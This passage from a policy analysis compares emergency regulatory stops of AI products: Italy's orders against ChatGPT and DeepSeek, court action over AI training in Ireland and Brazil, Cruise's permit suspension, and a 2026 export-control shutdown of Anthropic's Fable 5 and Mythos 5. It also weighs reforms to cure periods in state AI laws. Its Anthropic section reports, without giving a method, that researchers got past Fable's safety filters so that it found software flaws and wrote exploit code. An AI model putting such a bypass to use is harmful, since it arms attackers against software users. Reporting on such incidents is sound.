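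Italians regained access on April 28, before two further conditions were due. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15 and submit a plan for stricter age verification by May 31.

Most of these conditions would fit into a cure notice from an American state, and the 19 days to meet the first seven resemble a short cure period, but the service stayed off in the meantime. If the Garante had sent a notice on March 30 and had to wait 60 days, it could not have ordered a stop until May 29. ChatGPT actually returned, with the changes in place, a month before that date.

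### Two days from question to order

DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Italy in January 2025. On January 28, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the company for information, and the news agency ANSA (2025) reported that DeepSeek had 20 days to respond. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called this reply wholly insufficient.

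On January 30, 2025, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, declared DeepSeek's processing unlawful and ordered the company to stop. *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists several violations, including a privacy policy available only in English and the lack of a representative in the EU. The Garante called the ban "definitive" even though its investigation was only beginning.

DeepSeek had 20 days to respond, but the Garante could act as soon as it received an unsatisfactory answer. Under the Texas AI act, a company that sends an equally unhelpful reply on day 1 still has 59 days left to cure the violation.

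Later Italian orders also covered systems other than chatbots. Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*, on the authority's work in 2025, describes two. In October, the Garante temporarily barred the company behind Clothoff, a tool for making fake nude pictures, from processing personal data. It also suspended facial recognition at Milan's Linate airport, where a central database held biometric data on more than 24,500 passengers.

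The Garante doesn't always use emergency powers against chatbots. In July 2026 it fined Character.AI €158,000 after an ordinary investigation, according to *AI*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. Some of its concerns were the same as in the Replika case, including weak age checks and poor protection of minors.

### The urgency procedure in Article 66

Italy could act against OpenAI and DeepSeek largely on its own because neither company had a recognized base in the EU at the time. A company with such a base normally deals with a single "lead" authority in the country of its main European office. For many large American technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Authorities in other countries have to work through the lead authority, and that process can take years.

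Article 66 of the GDPR lets an authority bypass the usual cooperation procedure and impose provisional measures at once if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The measures apply only in its own country and last at most three months. The authority must tell the other European authorities and explain its reasons. If it thinks final measures are urgent too, it can ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for a binding decision within two weeks.

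Norway, which also applies the GDPR, took this route against Meta in July 2023. It imposed a three-month ban on Facebook and Instagram advertising based on tracking people's behaviour, and in October the European Data Protection Board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area. A short national order can therefore become a lasting European one, though this case was about advertising, not AI.

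Hamburg's data protection authority got less far when it tried to use Article 66 against AI training. In May 2025, it began an urgency procedure over Meta's plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts. Meanwhile, a consumer group had asked a court in Cologne to block the plan. The court, the first to consider the question, refused on May 23, four days before the training was due to begin, and Hamburg then dropped its own procedure. To act fast, a regulator has to take a position on the law before it is settled.

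### Stopping AI training in Ireland and Brazil

Ireland's data protection authority has to go to court for some urgent measures. Section 134 of the Irish Data Protection Act lets it ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit a company's data processing if there is an urgent need to act. It first used this power as a lead authority in August 2024, over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok.

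X began using the posts on May 7, but introduced safeguards only months later and did not give them to all users at once. The judge said on August 8 that this made the case urgent. X agreed the same day to suspend its use of posts it had processed between May 7 and August 1, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On September 4 it made that promise permanent. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) reports that X's European company gave the undertaking to the court, allowing the case to end.

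The court therefore never ruled on whether X had broken the law. By the time the court acted, the judge noted, X already seemed to be using the posts to train Grok. A promise about the data does not by itself remove what a model has learned from it. On September 4, the Data Protection Commission (2024) asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI training, because the same questions were coming up across the industry.

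Brazil acted much earlier in a similar case. Meta's new privacy policy, which allowed it to train AI on Brazilians' public posts, took effect on June 26, 2024. On July 2 the national data protection authority ordered Meta to suspend that part of the policy, citing a risk of serious harm that would be hard to repair. The authority set a fine of 50,000 reais, roughly $9,000, for each day Meta disobeyed.

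Such a fine is tiny for Meta, so it probably doesn't explain why the company complied. Meta even switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil in July while it negotiated. The authority lifted the order on August 30, after Meta agreed to notify users, make opting out easier, and exclude the data of people under 18 until the authority reached a final decision.

A few weeks can make a large difference in AI training. A regulator can keep people's data out of a model if it acts before the training, but after that it may have to ask the company to retrain the model.

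### A recommendation in South Korea

South Korea stopped new downloads of DeepSeek without issuing an order. Its Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to the company on January 31, 2025, the day after Italy's ban. DeepSeek appointed a local representative on February 10 and soon acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. The Commission recommended that DeepSeek withdraw the app while making improvements, and the company did so on February 15.

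People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use DeepSeek through its website. The Commission found that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The text of users' prompts went to a firm affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, revised its privacy policy, and put the app back in Korean app stores on April 28.

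The two DeepSeek cases began three days apart. Italy moved faster and imposed a broader ban, but South Korea got a local contact, a change in the company's practices and an agreed end to the case. One reason may be that DeepSeek wanted to stay in the Korean market, while it told Italy that it had never entered the Italian one.

### Cruise and the power to suspend a permit

California had a simpler way to stop Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Anyone running driverless cars on the state's public roads needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV's regulations let it suspend that permit immediately when public safety requires it.

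On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV met with Cruise the next day and later said the company had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged her. Cruise said it had played the whole video.

The DMV received the full recording on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public to use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver on board, which let it keep working on a fix.

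Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a crash. It never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

The DMV could stop the cars without first proving a violation in court, and it had set out in advance what would justify a suspension. But it took 11 days to act after it received the full video, even with a clear power, a serious injury and only one company to deal with. A regulator with a small staff and no permit system would probably have needed longer.

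### EU interim measures for platforms and competition

Article 70 of the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission order interim measures against very large online platforms before it finishes an investigation. To do so, the Commission must find a likely infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to users. The measures can apply only for a set period, which the Commission may renew.

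The threat of these measures has been enough to make a company withdraw a feature at least once. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission feared that the app would be addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had not assessed this risk before launch. On April 22, the Commission announced that it intended to suspend the rewards and gave TikTok two days to object. TikTok withdrew the rewards on April 24, and in August it made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU.

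That case suggests that the power could work against an AI product, although it did not involve one. The Commission could have proposed similar measures over Grok, because X is a very large platform. But most of the surge was over by the time the Commission opened its investigation, which would have made it harder to show an urgent risk. No interim order against X over Grok appears to be public.

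Competition authorities have used interim measures to protect rival companies in a dispute about AI services. In late 2025, Meta announced terms that would keep other companies' general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December to suspend those terms while its investigation continued, and in February 2026 the European Commission told Meta that it also intended to impose interim measures. Such measures require a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Harm to a chatbot's own users would not normally meet that test, however quickly it spreads.

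### US restraining orders

American consumer regulators can get a restraining order within a day, as Texas did against Discord. The best-known orders involving AI are against people who used it as a selling point. In September 2024, for instance, the FTC announced a case against Ascend Ecom, whose operators allegedly promised that "cutting edge" AI tools would help customers earn thousands of dollars a month from online shops. The FTC alleged losses of at least $25 million. A federal court temporarily halted the business and put it under a receiver, an independent person who runs a company for the court.

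The FTC can therefore use this legal route, but such cases rest on ordinary evidence, such as the advertisement and customers' financial losses. The agency doesn't have to explain why a model gives dangerous answers or what change would stop it. An order against a chatbot would need to define the forbidden behaviour clearly enough for the company to obey and for the court to detect a breach.

The Discord order avoided this difficulty because it named particular settings. A state could do the same with a chatbot, for example by asking a judge to make the company switch off image editing or go back to last week's version.

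### Did the stops work?

Companies with a lot to lose generally obeyed. Luka and OpenAI blocked users in Italy, Meta suspended its training in Brazil, and Cruise took its cars off the road. DeepSeek was the main exception. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that DeepSeek had only partly complied with the Garante's order. The app was no longer in the Italian app stores, but people who had already installed it could still use it, and anyone could still use the website.

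Even the app's disappearance from the app stores is weak evidence that the order worked. It happened on January 29, one day before the order, and the Garante's president told ANSA he didn't know whether his office was the reason.

Users also got around a block that the company did enforce. OpenAI identified Italian users mainly by their internet connection, which people can disguise with a virtual private network. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the ChatGPT ban significantly increased Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions. They measured this with Google searches and traffic on the anonymity network Tor, so they couldn't determine what share of ChatGPT's Italian users came back that way.

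If a chatbot is showing children sexual content, a block that stops most casual users still does a lot of good. It does much less to stop people from making deepfakes of others, because a few determined users can harm many victims.

The orders changed products more reliably than they stopped people from using them. OpenAI gave people new ways to object to the use of their data. Luka added age checks to all its registration pages, stopped offering sexual conversations to new users, and promised to remove them entirely for users in Italy.

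But some of these changes were weak. ChatGPT's first age check relied on the age that users entered. Replika's age verification still had several deficiencies more than two years after the order, according to a summary of the Italian decision by Moldova's National Center for Personal Data Protection. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, and Luka has appealed.

OpenAI also allegedly never ran the media campaign that Italy had required by May 15, 2023, one of the two conditions it could meet after the service returned. The case suggests that a company has a much stronger reason to meet a condition while its product is offline than after the regulator allows it to return.

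### What happened to the ChatGPT fine

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. It brought formal charges in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million on November 2, 2024, 19 months after the emergency order. The alleged violations included failing to report the data breach, having no legal basis for training its models, and not carrying out the media campaign.

OpenAI never had to pay. A court suspended the fine in March 2025 in return for a guarantee covering the full amount, and on March 18, 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision. It held that the Garante had lost the authority to decide the case on February 15, 2024, when Ireland's DPC recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base, and that the case should have moved to Ireland from then on. The Tribunale did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

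The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that ended before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The court rejected this distinction. It reasoned that a regulator's authority should not depend on how long a violation lasted, since a judge would then have to examine the violation just to find out who may investigate it. Authority depends instead on whether the regulator reached a final decision before the company's European base changed.

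OpenAI had created the subsidiary on March 24, 2023, four days after the data breach and six days before the emergency order. According to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, the court made no finding about the company's motives. Other European authorities with open cases against OpenAI had handed their files to Ireland.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the allegations now. ADVANT Nctm, a law firm, expects the Irish authority to take them up (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026). *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis from the French research group AI-Regulation Chair, doubts that it can, because OpenAI had no Irish base when the conduct took place. If it cannot, no authority could punish a company for what it did before opening a European office, and DeepSeek could escape a pending fine by opening one shortly before the decision.

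The ruling may not be final. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written just after the judgment, noted that an appeal was still possible. The Garante has removed the decision from its website, but its notice on the page for *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes the removal as temporary.

None of this affected the emergency order of March 2023. OpenAI had not challenged it in this case, and it had served its purpose within a month. The rest of the procedure took long enough for OpenAI to come under a different regulator, but the emergency order was over before that could matter. The Garante would find it harder to repeat the order against OpenAI today. It would normally have to leave the case to Ireland's regulator or rely on Article 66 of the GDPR, which limits emergency measures to three months.

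### What made speed possible?

The most effective tool was the power to withdraw a permit. Cruise needed the California DMV's permit to operate its driverless cars, and it could not run them on public roads in secret. Stock exchanges and the SEC have a similar advantage when they suspend trading. General-purpose chatbots need no such permit in Texas, Colorado or Italy, so a regulator there has to order the company to stop and then check that it has.

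Governments can sometimes use another field of law in place of a permit. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok nationally, which did not require xAI's cooperation.

Having a company in the regulator's jurisdiction mattered more for compliance than for speed. Italy's fastest order, against DeepSeek, was also its least effective, as DeepSeek had no European office. X's European company is in Dublin, so it could make a binding promise to the Irish High Court. A local presence probably also made the Linate airport order much easier to enforce than the one against Clothoff. American states are in a better position than Italy to enforce such orders, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American companies.

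Prior contact with the company was useful but not essential. The Garante acted against ChatGPT based on news reports, and substantive discussions began only after the service was offline. In South Korea, two weeks of contact persuaded DeepSeek to withdraw its app voluntarily. In the two DeepSeek cases, the requests for information partly served as a cure notice, because the company learned from them what worried the regulator. However, neither regulator had to wait a fixed time after sending them.

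The legal tests for using these powers were all fairly broad. Ireland's law requires an urgent need to protect people's rights, Brazil's regulator relied on the risk of harm that would be hard to repair, and California's rules refer to public safety. None sets a minimum number of victims or rate of harm, which would be difficult to measure within a week. They let the regulator act on incomplete evidence, before anyone has decided whether the company broke the law.

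## What does an immediate shutdown cost, and what protects against error?

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic take its two most powerful models offline because researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. The public model stayed off for more than 18 days. Anthropic's tests suggest that the method gave users little they couldn't get from older models, so the shutdown was probably broader and longer than the danger justified. Customers and security teams lost tools they relied on, and no court ruled on the order. US law often lets an agency act before it holds a hearing, but courts expect good evidence beforehand and a prompt hearing afterwards. The government showed Anthropic little evidence and did not promise a hearing.

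### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters to block dangerous security work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it to defend against cyberattacks.

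Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought this up with White House officials on a call about another topic. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

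The times below are Eastern Time and come mainly from Anthropic and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| Thursday, June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass |
| Friday, June 12, 1pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
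| June 12, 5:21pm | A Commerce Department letter bars access by foreign nationals |
| June 12, about 10pm | Both models are offline for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce lets approved organizations and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. Americans could in theory have kept using Fable 5. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users.

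The 90-minute demand resembled a cure notice because the company could have avoided the order by complying. The cure period in the Texas AI act is 60 days.

### What is an "is informed" letter?

The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. This "is informed" letter is confidential, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, and it takes effect at once. The office doesn't have to publish a draft rule and collect comments first, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

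Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the office has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before it announced a broader public rule. The earlier letters usually concerned particular buyers, whereas the June letter covered every foreign national in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the office require a licence if an export poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

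It is doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not the model. The export-control office advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

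The government has some arguments. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a cyberweapon. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible before the letter became public. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written afterwards, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat ordinary use as a release of the technology. Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention individual answers, which makes Rozenshtein's theory harder to apply.

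### The government's case

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had warned that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so officials had reason to worry about a way around Fable's filters. At least five companies besides Amazon contacted the administration that week.

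Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, said the government had asked chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes a senior official who spoke of "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic told the outlet that the company never refused to fix anything and was in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

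The government and Anthropic already distrusted each other. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable's release. This may explain why the order included Mythos 5, although Amazon's researchers had bypassed the filters on Fable 5.

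The order did produce some results. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. But Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so it's hard to tell how much of this it would have done without a shutdown.

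### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic made most of its objections on the first evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had described the bypass to the company only verbally. Anthropic said the flaws Fable had found were minor and previously known, and that other public models could find them too.

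In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic asked to write the exploit code could do it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models. If these results are right, switching off Fable 5 took nothing away from an attacker who knew about the other models.

Anthropic had an interest in these results, and its first statement left out the exploit code, which it acknowledged only on June 30. But some outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's findings, told Axios that the government's response did not fit them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. By late June, the government had still not publicly explained its concern, so outsiders could not check whether it knew of something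 worse.

Lawyers criticized this secrecy and the decision to act against only one company. Just Security pointed out that other developers could not tell whether their models had the same weakness or would face the same order. Axios quoted an official who said that only Anthropic's models had reached a dangerous level. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that officials were not concerned about Anthropic alone. But OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product already in use.

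Many observers suspected retaliation because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised the June order and linked it to that dispute. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court found in August that the government's actions in the Pentagon dispute were retaliatory, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Neither court ruled on the export controls, so the suspicion about the June order remains unproven.

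### What did the shutdown cost?

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use Anthropic's other models, so most of them lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model, which is minor for someone drafting emails.

Businesses that had built products on Fable lost more. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose legal software company, relied on Anthropic's models and employed developers in Canada. It sued the government on June 23 and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion was describing its own losses as a plaintiff, and it had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days before the shutdown. But other customers also had to identify which of their systems used the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company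 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find every connection, disable or reroute it, and record when they did so.

The order also harmed security teams, though less visibly. Trusted organizations were using Mythos to find and repair flaws before criminals could exploit them, and they had to stop. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban included cyber defenders in allied countries. The UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access. The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign researchers from using the models, some of whom may have been the people best able to repair the filters.

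The fix also has a continuing drawback, because the new filter blocks harmless requests during coding and debugging more often than the old one did.

Other harms from a shutdown depend on what companies and governments now expect. A technology industry source said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington could switch it off. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again and that this could damage the company's reputation regardless of how a dispute ended, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

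A power to stop a product immediately also gives officials leverage over a company they dislike. A company whose best models are offline has a strong reason to accept the government's terms, even if they have little to do with the original danger. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic doesn't keep its commitments. One person familiar with the matter told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June order turned the administration's voluntary testing framework into a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only".

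### How long is a precautionary stop worth it?

A stop can be reasonable even if the danger later turns out to be small, because officials have to decide before they know. Suppose a shutdown costs customers and the company $10 million a day. If the bypass is truly dangerous, leaving the model online would cause $500 million of damage a day. The stop is worthwhile as long as:

probability of danger × $500 million > $10 million

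The stop costs $10 million a day and prevents more expected damage than that whenever the probability is above 2%. If officials think on the first day that the probability is 10%, the stop prevents $50 million of expected damage a day, a net gain of $40 million. If two days of testing then show that other models can do the same things, and the probability falls to 1%, the stop prevents only $5 million of expected damage a day, which is less than it costs.

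If officials lift the shutdown after two days, the expected net gain is $80 million. If they keep it for 18 days, each of the last 16 days loses $5 million, which cancels the gain. This invented example shows why a quick review matters more than certainty at the start.

A regulator is less likely to order a shutdown by mistake when the harm is visible. Grok's pictures were already public in January, so a regulator who ordered X to switch off image editing would have known that people were being harmed. In June, by contrast, nobody had publicly identified an attack that used Amazon's method.

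### When can the government act before a hearing?

A federal restraining order has protections against error beyond the irreparable-harm test and the 14-day limit. To get one without notifying the company, the applicant must submit a sworn account of specific facts, and its lawyer must explain in writing why notice should not be required. The company can then ask the judge to lift the order after giving the applicant two days' notice.

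Agencies that act without a judge still have to respect the Constitution, which forbids the federal government to take liberty or property without "due process of law". In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court explained how to decide what process is due. Courts weigh:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
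- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards

George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court allowed this, partly because such decisions relied on medical reports and Eldridge could recover the missed payments if he won later.

*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) applied similar reasoning to an emergency. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) suspended a bank president whom a grand jury had charged with a felony. The president could request a hearing within 30 days, and the agency then had up to 60 days to decide. The Court unanimously upheld this procedure, holding that an important government interest can justify acting before a hearing if there is substantial assurance that the action is not baseless. The indictment provided that assurance because an independent body, the grand jury, had already found probable cause.

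A hearing held after a shutdown must come soon enough to be useful. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on a horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend the trainer before a hearing, but ruled against the state because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterward, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone decided whether it was justified.

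Some of these protections apply even in national security cases. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a US Navy site. A federal appeals court held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

### How does the June order measure up?

| | Restraining order without notice | Suspension in *Mallen* | June 12 letter |
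|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge | The FDIC | The Commerce Department |
| Evidence needed first | Sworn account of specific facts | A grand jury indictment, and a possible threat to depositors or public confidence | The department's own finding of a security risk |
| End date | At most 14 days, unless extended | Until the criminal case ends, unless the FDIC lifts it sooner | "Until further notice" |
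| Chance to contest it | Motion to lift it on two days' notice | Hearing within 30 days of a request | No guaranteed hearing; the company could apply for a licence |

Nothing public shows that an independent body examined Amazon's findings before the order, as the grand jury had examined the charges in *Mallen*. According to Anthropic, the government's own AI testers, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong. Asking the center to compare Fable with a few other models before the order, or during the first weekend, might have settled the main dispute.

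**Reasons and a chance to respond.** Anthropic had some opportunity to argue its case, because officials spoke with the company for hours that Friday, but it's difficult to answer a concern without knowing the details. Much of the evidence apparently wasn't secret. By that evening Anthropic had obtained a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and it soon shared that report with Moussouris. Under the reasoning in *Ralls*, the government would have struggled to justify withholding such a report.

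A judge would probably have asked why the order covered Mythos 5 and whether a narrower measure would have been enough. When Fable's filters block a request, an older model answers it. Anthropic could perhaps have sent every security-related request to that model for a few days and left the rest of Fable online. An export licence is a poor tool for that kind of limit because it controls who may use a product, not what the product does. For example, the June order barred a Canadian developer of legal software but would not have barred an American criminal.

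**Time limit.** The order had no end date. If it had carried a restraining order's 14-day limit, it would have expired on June 26, the day Commerce allowed the partial return, and a single extension could have lasted until July 10. By that standard, 18 days was not unusually long. But Lutnick could keep the order in place past the first 14 days without justifying it to anyone, whereas a judge would have required the government to justify an extension.

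Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day, which may have resolved the matter faster than a formal hearing would have. But those officials belonged to the administration that had imposed the order, and they had published no criteria for lifting it. Four House members asked for such criteria in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had first received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem.

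Under the *Mathews* test, both sides had a lot at stake. Anthropic and its customers could not recover the lost weeks, whereas Eldridge could recover missed payments, and the disputed facts made a mistake fairly likely. But courts give great weight to national security, and a judge might well have allowed the government to act before any review. The government would have found it much harder to defend the lack of any guaranteed review afterwards.

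The government might also have argued that due process did not apply. The Supreme Court held in a 1904 case about imported tea that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That argument is weaker for contracts with customers inside the United States. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most federal rules on agency procedure and court review. Companies can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers.

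No court resolved any of this. Anthropic did not sue over the June order, perhaps because it thought negotiation would be faster. Legion dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A short emergency order can easily end before a judge reviews it, so the right to sue afterwards gave Anthropic's customers little protection.

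In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, Amodei had proposed a similar process with third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. Several bills in Congress would create a power to block deployments, but none had become law by early December 2026.

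## How could a law keep the chance to cure and still stop fast harm?

The simplest change would be to let a cure period delay penalties but not court orders. A company would still have 60 days to fix an honest mistake without penalty, but the attorney general could ask a judge to stop a fast harm on the first day. Legislators could also limit the right to cure to missing paperwork, require companies to switch off a faulty feature before the 60 days begin, or require independent proof of a fix. Three bills in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models, but the July 2026 version of one covers only disasters on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it would not have stopped the Grok images.

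Each option suits some violations better than others. Three hypothetical cases show the differences:

- An employer screens job applicants with software and doesn't tell them.
- An image tool makes 200,000 sexualized pictures of people a day, roughly Grok's rate.
- A hiring system wrongly rejects 20 applicants a day because of a hidden bias, and nobody has noticed for two years.

### Limit the right to cure to paperwork

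A legislature could keep the right to cure only for duties to inform people and keep records. State privacy regulators got their quickest results with violations of these duties. The clause might read: "The attorney general may not sue over a missing notice, explanation or record until 60 days after notifying the company. No other violation carries a right to cure." The attorney general could then sue over the image tool or the hiring system immediately.

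However, missing paperwork can hide a more serious harm. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to ask for a human review or to suspect bias. A notice posted on day 59 helps future applicants but not her. The clause should therefore define a cure to include telling the people the company failed to inform, if it has their contact details.

### Delay the penalty but not the court order

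Alternatively, the cure period could block only penalties: "For 60 days after the notice, the attorney general may not seek a civil penalty, but may ask a court for an injunction or restraining order at any time." Texas's general consumer law is a partial model, since it lets the state skip its seven-day notice in an emergency. The Texas AI act's 60-day bar now covers both injunctions and penalties, so it would need only a small amendment.

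With this change, a state could have gone to court over Grok in the first days of January. The employer with the missing notice would still get its 60 days to cure, because no attorney general would rush to court over a missing notice.

A court order requires evidence and lawyers, though, and a small office may not have enough of either within a week. The clause also does little to deter companies, because one that obeys the judge and documents its fix within 60 days pays no penalty for the pictures its tool has already made. Legislators could add a sentence like the one in California's data breach law, under which improving security after a breach does not cure that breach. The company would then avoid penalties only for harm it had undone.

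### Stop first, cure afterwards

A stricter law would make the company stop before the cure period begins: "A company that receives a notice of continuing harm to people must switch off the feature, or return to the last version without the fault, within 24 hours. The 60 days begin when it has done so." Italy handled ChatGPT in much the same way in 2023, and OpenAI met the main conditions within a month.

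If a regulator had sent X such a notice on January 2 and X had obeyed the next day, X would have turned the feature off about five days before it first restricted it. At the average rate reported by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that would have prevented about 1.4 million images, nearly half of the total the Center reported.

The stop can also deter companies without any penalty. In the earlier chatbot example, a company could spend $1 million on safeguards or accept a one-in-ten chance of violating the law and getting caught. Suppose the product earns $1 million a day and is stopped for the ten days the company needs to fix it. Skipping the safeguards would then cost 0.1 × ($0.5 million + $10 million) = $1.05 million on average, slightly more than the safeguards. The effect is much weaker for a feature that earns little.

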